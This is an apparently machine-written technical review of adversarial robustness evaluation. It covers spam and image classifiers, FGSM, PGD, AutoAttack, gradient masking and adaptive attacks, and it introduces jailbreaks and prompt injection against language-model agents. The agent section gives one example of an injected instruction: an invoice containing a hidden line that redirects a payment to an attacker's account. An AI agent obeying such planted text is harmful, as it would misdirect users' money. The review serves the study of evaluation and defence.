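# Adversarial Robustness Evaluation, from Machine Learning Classifiers to Conversations with LLM Agents

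## Background: adversarial examples, language models and agents

Adversarial evaluation measures how a machine learning model performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. An ordinary test takes its inputs from the same source as the training data and counts how many the model gets right. An adversarial test adds an attacker, either a person or a program. Before the test starts, the evaluator writes down the attacker's goal, its knowledge of the model, the actions it may take and the resources it may use. Security researchers call this a threat model. The test then measures how often the attacker succeeds within those limits.

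Researchers developed adversarial robustness evaluation on classifiers, first spam filters and malware detectors and later image recognisers. They now apply it to language models, which hold conversations, and to agents, which are language models that can also send mail, move money or run programs.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate for a message, or one of the ten digits for a picture. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. During training, an algorithm runs the classifier on examples with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The loss on a picture of a 3 is small if the classifier gives "3" a high probability, and large if it gives most of the probability to "7".

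The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss rises or falls when that weight increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights in many small steps, in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can also hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss would change if each *input* value changed. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, this gives 784 slopes, one per pixel. The attacker then uses these slopes to change the picture in ways that increase the loss, which makes the classifier's output worse. Training does the opposite by changing the weights to reduce the loss.

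### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Developers estimate a classifier's accuracy using a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training. The estimate is sound for future inputs from the same source. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that it assumes the process producing the data does not depend on the classifier. Spammers deliberately violate that assumption by finding out which messages the filter blocks and rewriting the next batch to get past it.

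Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. An ordinary test estimates an average over typical inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

One common measure of robustness, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, lets the attacker replace each $x$ with the worst input $x'$ that lies within a permitted distance $\epsilon$ of it:

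$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The only new element is the maximum, which is harder to estimate than the average. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate the average, but sampling typical inputs does not estimate the maximum, because the worst input near a given photograph may be one that no camera would produce. Evaluators usually can't calculate the maximum exactly either, so they search for bad inputs and report the worst they find.

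Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so it would rarely distinguish this system from one that never fails. A tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. That failure rate may be acceptable for users who encounter inputs at random, but an attacker needs only one failing input, and can search for it deliberately and then reuse it.

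If a capable attacker tries hard to break a system and fails, that is strong evidence that the system will not break by chance either.

### From spam filters to image recognisers

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its beginning to 2004 and object to the habit of starting with neural networks ten years later. The first clear case was spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter, the standard kind at the time, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the evidence. One of their data sets came from a linguistics mailing list and had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. On the unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter completely could add up to 20 words to each message,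 the filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408.

Overall accuracy understates this collapse because most of the mail is legitimate and the spammer cannot alter it. Accuracy falls only from about 97% to 83%, which is also what a filter that blocked nothing would score.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the spammer's best move. It brought the misses back down to 93, with no false alarms, but it relied on each side knowing the other's costs and methods. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the same words looked innocent in some rounds and suspicious in others, and the filter's performance swung between two levels without settling.

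The following year, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) measured how much protection detectors of malicious PDF files gain when the attacker knows less about them. These detectors count keywords in the file's structure. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear detector, whose score is a weighted sum of the counts, an attacker with full knowledge almost always evaded detection with 5 to 10 additions. Another attacker, without access to the detector's internals, trained a stand-in on just 100 files labelled by the real detector and did only slightly worse. Lowd and Meek were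 right that full knowledge is an unrealistic assumption, but in this case the attacker's limited knowledge gave the detector little protection.

The paper's main technical step was to follow the gradient, which made it possible to attack nonlinear classifiers as well. Many researchers had hoped that these would resist attack. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear PDF detector, and they credited the detector's complicated internal transformation. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which was in effect one for linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the gradient paper, and they later used its method to show that such detectors were vulnerable. Evaluators have since had to consider whether a low success rate is due to a weak attack rather than a strong model.

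Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, without any security problem in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to visualise what an image network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network label it differently. They expected to see altered objects or backgrounds, but the changes were nearly invisible. They named the resulting pictures *adversarial examples*.

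Their figures for handwritten digits show how much more often a network can fail on chosen inputs than on typical ones. Three small networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Random noise with an average size of 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error only to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of about the same size, but chosen to cause errors, raised it to 100%. The 100% is unsurprising because the researchers searched until each label changed, but they were surprised that such small changes were enough.

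A rough calculation helps explain the gap. Suppose a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and the weights all have the same size $w$ but varying signs. Random changes of plus or minus 0.06 mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about $0.06 \times \sqrt{784} \times w$, or $1.7w$. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight, the changes all add up and move the score by $47w$, which is 28 times as far. Neural networks are more complicated than this, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the field has struggled to explain fully why the vulnerability exists.

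Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, then tested them on two others. A network of a different shape, trained on the same data, misclassified 26% of them, and one trained on separate data misclassified about 6%. When the researchers enlarged the changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused error rates under 3%. The weakness is therefore not just an accident of one training run, and this transfer is also why an attacker with a stand-in model can do so well.

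Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such errors can coexist with high accuracy because adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set rarely or never contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every image in it. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". It also noted that linear classifiers have the same problem, so it is not specific to deep networks.

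The idea that an adversarial change must be tiny comes from this work on images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, carefully crafted change to a real one, such as an altered panda picture that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Carlini and colleagues use a wider definition, which is the useful one for language models: any input designed to force an erroneous output. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the change must be minimal. They argue that minimal changes suit the study of a network's stability, but that an attacker who can change more will do so. The spammer's extra words, for example, were in plain sight, and the message still advertised its product.

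### Language models, conversations and agents

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. After "The capital of France is", it gives most of the probability to "Paris". It writes a whole reply by adding one piece to the text and repeating the calculation.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to answer its customers. The operator, here the bank, places a *system prompt* before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. This text might limit the model to questions about accounts and rule out investment advice. A *turn* is one message to the model together with its reply, such as a customer asking what a replacement card costs and the model giving the price. A *conversation* is a series of turns. The model normally receives the earlier turns along with each new message, so the customer can then ask how long delivery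 takes without mentioning the card again. An attacker can exploit this, because a request that fails at the start may succeed after several harmless-looking messages have changed the text the model is continuing.

The bank's model becomes an *agent* once it can act through tools, for instance by opening an invoice a customer has received and paying it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions browsing the web and using a command line as typical actions.

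A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get a model to produce something it should refuse, as when a customer tries to talk a bank's assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter. A *prompt injection* consists of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, meant to divert the agent from its user's task. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling the agent to send the payment to a stranger's account. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker may never exchange a message with the model. Terms vary in the literature. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, call the hidden kind "indirect prompt injection" and list it separately from attacks that a user types in.

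Their taxonomy covers both classifiers and generative models, and sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and can do. The vocabulary seems to carry over to language models, but Rando and colleagues doubt that the measurements do. An attack on an image classifier had a clear goal (a wrong label), a limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, and a score, the accuracy that remained. Each of these is harder to define for a language model. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so someone has to judge the replies. Limiting the size of a change makes sense for images, because turning a cat into a dog should change the label, but a model should not help with fraud however the user words the request. Text is also made of discrete words, and gradient-based methods work less well on it. Rando and colleagues are arguing for a position, but the record on classifiers supports their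 warning, because robustness to even small changes in images, the easy version of the problem, remains largely unsolved.

Conversations and tools bring further difficulties. The attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message, so the inputs depend on the target's behaviour. Replies that each look acceptable may together break the rules. With an agent, the failure may be an irreversible payment, even if everything the agent wrote was polite and correct. Which practices that researchers developed on classifiers still hold when the target replies over many turns and can act?

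## Measuring a classifier's robustness by attacking it

An adversarial test of a classifier estimates its *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every allowed change. With $n$ test inputs, and with $f(x)$ standing here for the label that the classifier gives to $x$:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x_i,x')\le\epsilon\big]$$

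The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The allowed changes include making no change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on unaltered inputs, which researchers call *clean accuracy*.

Nobody can check every allowed change to a photograph. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. If the attacker may move each value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, each value has up to 17 settings, and the number of allowed pictures has about 3,780 digits.

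Evaluators instead search within the limit for the input $x'$ with the highest loss $L(f(x'),y)$, where $f(x')$ is again the classifier's full output, with a score for each class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe this as the common approach. The loss changes gradually and has a gradient that can guide the search, whereas the predicted label stays the same until it flips. When the search ends, the evaluator checks the predicted label. If it is wrong, the attack has *broken* that input.

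### What the attacker may change, and what it knows

The formula needs a measure $D$ of the size of a change. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The $L_\infty$ size is the largest single change, 0.04. The $L_2$ size is the straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. The $L_0$ size is the number of values that changed, 2. An $L_\infty$ limit therefore allows faint changes to every value, while an $L_0$ limit allows large changes to a few values.

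A robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with its measure and $\epsilon$, because limits in different measures are not interchangeable. Two common limits for CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1, are $L_\infty\le 8/255$ (about 0.031) and $L_2\le 0.5$. Changing every value in a picture by 8/255 satisfies the $L_\infty$ limit but produces an $L_2$ change of about 1.74, which exceeds the $L_2$ limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 satisfies the $L_2$ limit but exceeds the $L_\infty$ limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the $L_2$ limit as the weaker threat, and classifiers score much higher under it.

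Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly. They still defend them, arguing that a classifier that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, although passing the small-change test does not show that it withstands other changes. They also hold attackers to the stated limit. If a developer claims robustness up to an $L_2$ size of 1.5, an attack that works at 3 may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim.

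The threat model also specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular one, such as "legitimate" for a malicious file. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, so it can calculate gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Evaluations differ in whether this attacker sees every class's score or only the winning label, and in whether its queries are limited.

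Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests even for models whose developers keep the weights private. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a secret, as with an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to the network's output does not qualify, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

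### A linear classifier, worked by hand

For a linear classifier, the worst allowed change takes one line of arithmetic. Take three inputs $x=(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ and weights $w=(2,\,-1,\,0.5)$, with no constant term. The classifier answers "class A" when the score is positive and "class B" when it is negative. Here the score is

$$2(0.3)-1(0.2)+0.5(0.4)=0.6-0.2+0.2=0.6$$

so the answer is class A, which is correct. The attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$ and wants to push the score below zero. Lowering the first input by $\epsilon$ takes $2\epsilon$ off the score. The second weight is negative, so raising that input by $\epsilon$ takes off another $\epsilon$, and lowering the third takes off $0.5\epsilon$. No allowed change does better than these three together, so the largest possible drop is

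$$(2+1+0.5)\,\epsilon=3.5\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ the score falls to 0.25 at worst, and the class does not change. With $\epsilon=0.2$ the attacker can reach the input $(0.1,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, whose score is −0.1, and the class flips. The worst-case score reaches zero at $\epsilon=0.6/3.5$, or about 0.171.

There are eight possible patterns of plus and minus 0.2 on three inputs, and only one of them flips the class. The next best pattern lowers the score by 0.5, which is not enough. An evaluator who tried one pattern at random would miss the failure seven times out of eight, and the chance of finding it falls quickly as inputs are added. The result also depends on how the size of the perturbation is measured. Under an $L_2$ limit of 0.2, the largest drop is $0.2\times\sqrt{2^2+1^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.46$, which is too small to change the class.

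### The fast gradient sign method

The attacker in the example needed only the sign of each weight. For a linear score, those signs come straight from the gradient with respect to the input. The 2014 paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* applied the same rule to neural networks and named it the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

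Here $\nabla_x L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input value. The method uses only their signs. It adds $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive slope, subtracts $\epsilon$ from every value with a negative slope, and clips the results to the legal brightness range. It needs only one gradient calculation per picture, so it takes very little compute.

FGSM finds the worst change exactly on the linear classifier above. But a network's loss is curved, so the slopes at $x$ may be different at a distance of $\epsilon$. Suppose the loss rises while a pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.52 and then falls again. With $\epsilon=0.03$, FGSM jumps to 0.53 and misses the peak. A picture that the network still classifies correctly after FGSM may therefore be misclassified after a different change well within the limit.

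### Projected gradient descent

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. (The name comes from methods that minimise a function; here the steps go uphill.) Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, write the update for an $L_\infty$ limit as

$$x^{t+1}=P\Big(x^{t}+\eta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

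where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which brings the picture back within the limit. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within the limit to the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current picture and move every value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: return any value that has gone too far to the nearest allowed one.
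4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, say 100.
5. Restart from a new random change, and count the picture as broken if any run ends in a wrong label.

For a pixel of brightness 100 out of 255, a limit of 8 allows values from 92 to 108. With a step of 2, if the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the slope stays positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Under an $L_2$ limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is $\epsilon$. Restarts help because a search that only climbs can get stuck on a minor peak, and a different start may lead to a higher one.

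Croce and Hein found two weak points in PGD as evaluators usually run it, one of which is the fixed step size. In their tests the loss levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer added little, and the number of steps was a poor guide to the strength of the attack. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stalled, it halves the step and continues from the image with the highest loss so far. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 classifiers.

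The other weak point is the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If a classifier's raw scores for three classes are 5, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, the probability of that class is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged, but it raises the probability to 0.99995 and brings the loss close to zero. With a large enough factor, the computer rounds the slopes to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move the input. This is a simple case of *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attack although the model is no safer.

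Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the *difference of logits ratio* (logits are the raw scores):

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1 and the correct class has the 5, the value is $-(5-4)/(5-1)=-0.25$, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it. The value is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

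### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradients altogether. Their attack is a black-box random search that reads only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. It tries to lower the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

$$f_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x')$$

or the correct class's score minus the best wrong one.

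In each round, the attack picks a random square patch of the picture. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it shifts the colours in the patch by the full amount allowed and queries the classifier. If a picture of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat" and 6.4 for "dog", its margin is 0.7. The attack keeps a change that reduces the margin to 0.5 and discards one that raises it to 0.8. Once the margin is below zero, the label is wrong and the attack has succeeded. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.

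On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of this type under an $L_\infty$ limit. It also did better than some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. In principle a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, but a particular gradient-based attack may still do worse than random search.

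### AutoAttack: four attacks and one count

No single attack is best on every classifier. Croce and Hein therefore combined four in a package called AutoAttack and fixed all the settings, so that an evaluator has nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
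- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also against nine classes in turn. On the linear example, an attack of this type would look for the break-even change of 0.171, and the input counts as broken if that lies within the limit.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. An input counts toward robust accuracy only if its label stays correct under *every* allowed change, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out.

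Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of the 900 and attack B breaks 280. Together they break 400 different images, because 180 fall to both. The remaining 500 images give a robust accuracy of 50%. Reporting A alone would give 60%, B alone 62%, and their average 61%, all of which are too high. With only the two counts, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 32%, if the attacks broke entirely different images, to 60%, if A broke every image that B broke. An evaluator therefore has to record results for each image to know how much the attacks overlap.

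Attack success rate and robust accuracy have different denominators, which can also mislead readers. The attacks caused the classifier to mislabel 400 of the 900 images it had labelled correctly, a success rate of 44%. Robust accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 images and counts the 100 original mistakes as failures, so it is 50%.

Croce and Hein's results include a real case of this kind. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 92.80%, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left 33.61% of the images correctly classified, and FAB left 31.19%. All four attacks together left 29.35%, so of the 10,000 test images, the other three attacks broke 184 that FAB missed. The classifier's developers had reported 58.6%. For many other classifiers, using all four attacks lowers accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point more than the best single attack does.

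Its larger benefit is that it protects against one attack failing badly. On one classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, while the version with the DLR loss left none. On another, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 classifiers from published defence papers, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the other classifier, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the developers had obtained by running PGD with 180 restarts, using far more computation than AutoAttack.

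Plain PGD is a better guide when the classifier's gradients are sound. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Swin-L, a large network, kept 63.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The smaller ResNet-101 kept 46.5% and 42.2%. Researchers still report both attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives results for FGSM, PGD, the worst case over several attacks on each image, and AutoAttack.

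### The RobustBench leaderboard in 2026

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, runs AutoAttack on published classifiers under fixed threat models. It also accepts results from outside attacks designed for a particular model, and ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each. The table below lists the best entries in 2026. The ImageNet row covers only the models that RobustBench offers for download, so it omits a few from the full leaderboard.

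| Images | Allowed change | Best model, clean | Best model, robust | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty\le 8/255$ | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2\le 0.5$ | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty\le 4/255$ | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0% |

All three attacks are untargeted. The robust models rely mainly on *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. The first CIFAR-10 model in the table comes from a 2024 paper and also learned from 300 million synthetic images. Under the same limit, a well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 classifies 44.04% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy under attack rose almost 30 points in six years, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of these small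 pictures when an attacker can make changes a person would hardly notice. The ImageNet figure is lower even though the limit is half as large, partly because the classifier must distinguish 1,000 classes.

The leaders are well above the average. Bunzel counted 98 robust models in the first category, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, and 30 for ImageNet, with a mean of 46.69%. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 and 8.5 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 estimate is rougher because Bunzel had to use a related design as the comparison for over half the models.

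Small differences between sources may reflect only the choice of test images. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 59.56% for the Swin-L network that Reznik and colleagues used, while they report 62.3% on their 1,000 images. With a sample of that size, chance typically shifts the result by about 1.5 percentage points.

A high rank on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well a classifier handles changes outside the threat model. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and three robust ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, while the robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of image corruption, however.

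Reznik and colleagues looked for a different kind of failure by generating 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices on its own images about half the time, but the average for each pair had to be half because exactly one of the two models matched each choice. The result for 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images is more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

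### Why the result is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that a harmful change to the input exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. True robust accuracy on the inputs tested can therefore be lower than the measured figure but never higher. In the worked example, a third attack might break another 50 of the surviving 500 images and lower the result to 45%. This is why Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Liu and colleagues later reported lower robust accuracy than existing attacks had found on nearly 50 defended models, using about a tenth of the steps.

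The second entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking shows how this can change a conclusion. It is the leading model with a component called MeanSparse added after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with the leading model's 73.71%, and Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack alone, names it the most robust model. RobustBench places it second because an *adaptive* attack, one adjusted to the added component, lowered its score to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added altered pictures made to fool the model it was based on.

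Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One model far down the same table has a proof that no change within the 8/255 limit can reduce its accuracy below 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true value lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 points apart. Obtaining this guarantee meant accepting a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The leading models have no comparable proof, so confidence in their scores depends on how thoroughly they have been attacked.

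## Checking that the attack was strong enough

When an attack on a classifier fails, it may have missed a harmful change to the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that breaks a defence (any modification meant to make a model robust), while the developer has to show that no method does. An evaluator who reports high robust accuracy therefore also needs evidence that the attack was strong.

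### Gradient masking

The design of many defences masks their gradients, often without the developers noticing. Adversarial inputs still exist, but an attack that follows the gradients no longer finds them.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros before it reaches the network. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and so does nearly every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the code, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The developers wrote a special attack for these codes, and the network still classified 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a limit of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but replaced its steps with a gradual ramp when calculating slopes, a technique they call *backward pass differentiable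 approximation* (BPDA). Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence switches off a random part of the network on each run, the gradients from one run may be wrong for the next. Averaging the gradients over ten runs at every step of the attack reduced one such defence's accuracy to 0%. Very long chains of calculation are another cause, because gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control along the chain.

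Masking often gives itself away through results that a sound attack could not produce. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative search has more chances to find a failure, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. When the developers of thermometer encoding added adversarial training, their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but pictures made to fool a different network left only 67%.
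- Random sampling finds harmful changes that the gradient-based search missed.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate, even though it permits every change that the smaller one did.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the permitted change. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may move each value by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing.

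These signs are contradictions between the results of different attacks or different limits, so they don't appear if all the attacks fail consistently. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, found two published defences that generally passed the tests but still lost much of their accuracy under a new attack that used directions from a second, unmasked network.

Naseer and colleagues traced the problem to *label smoothing*, a common technique that trains the network to give less confident answers. In their own demonstration, the training target for a picture of a cat was 25% for "cat" and about 8% for each of the other nine classes. They combined this with adversarial training that used a one-step attack from a distant random start. Increasing the smoothing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. The training had flattened the loss near the pictures,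 where PGD searches for a direction.

### The 2018 re-test and the checklist

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%. They kept their attacks within the limits that each defence's developers had set. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the researchers could not push either below its claimed accuracy.

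One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled from the choices instead of trying them all, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

The next year Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of errors that had invalidated earlier evaluations. Its core, roughly in the order in which an evaluator would work, is:

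1. State the threat model precisely enough that an experiment could refute the claim, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
2. Design an adaptive attack for this particular defence and run it on the complete system, including any filter or preprocessing. Standard attacks come with settings that suit older defences.
3. Report accuracy on clean inputs. If the defence can reject inputs, show how many harmless ones it rejects at each threshold.
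4. Check that the search has finished. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.
5. Plot the success rate against the size of the permitted change, and extend the plot until the attack always succeeds.
6. Add attacks of different kinds, including one without gradients and one that transfers pictures from a similar network. Several near-identical attacks add little, and the attack used in training should not be the only one in the test.
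7. Test the attack itself on an undefended version of the model, or on a defence already known to be broken. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defence means nothing.
8. Publish the code and the trained model. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all. Evaluators should instead imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary and ask what it would try against the defence being tested.

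### Adaptive attacks that were still too weak

Developers took up part of this advice quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that came with an adaptive test rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced each one's accuracy well below its published figure. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the developers' own. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

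One of the 13 defences showed no sign of masking, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected it to hold. It had a separate detector for each of the ten classes. If the classifier labelled a picture "dog", the dog detector rejected the picture when its score was too low. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker had to fool the classifier and the dog detector at the same time. The developers' attack fooled the classifier first, then raised whichever wrong-class detector's score was highest. It could therefore use up the permitted change raising the truck detector's score on a picture labelled "dog", which the defence would still reject.

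Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, pushed both the classifier and that class's detector towards it, and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of harmless pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The optimiser had worked properly, but the loss the developers gave it could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

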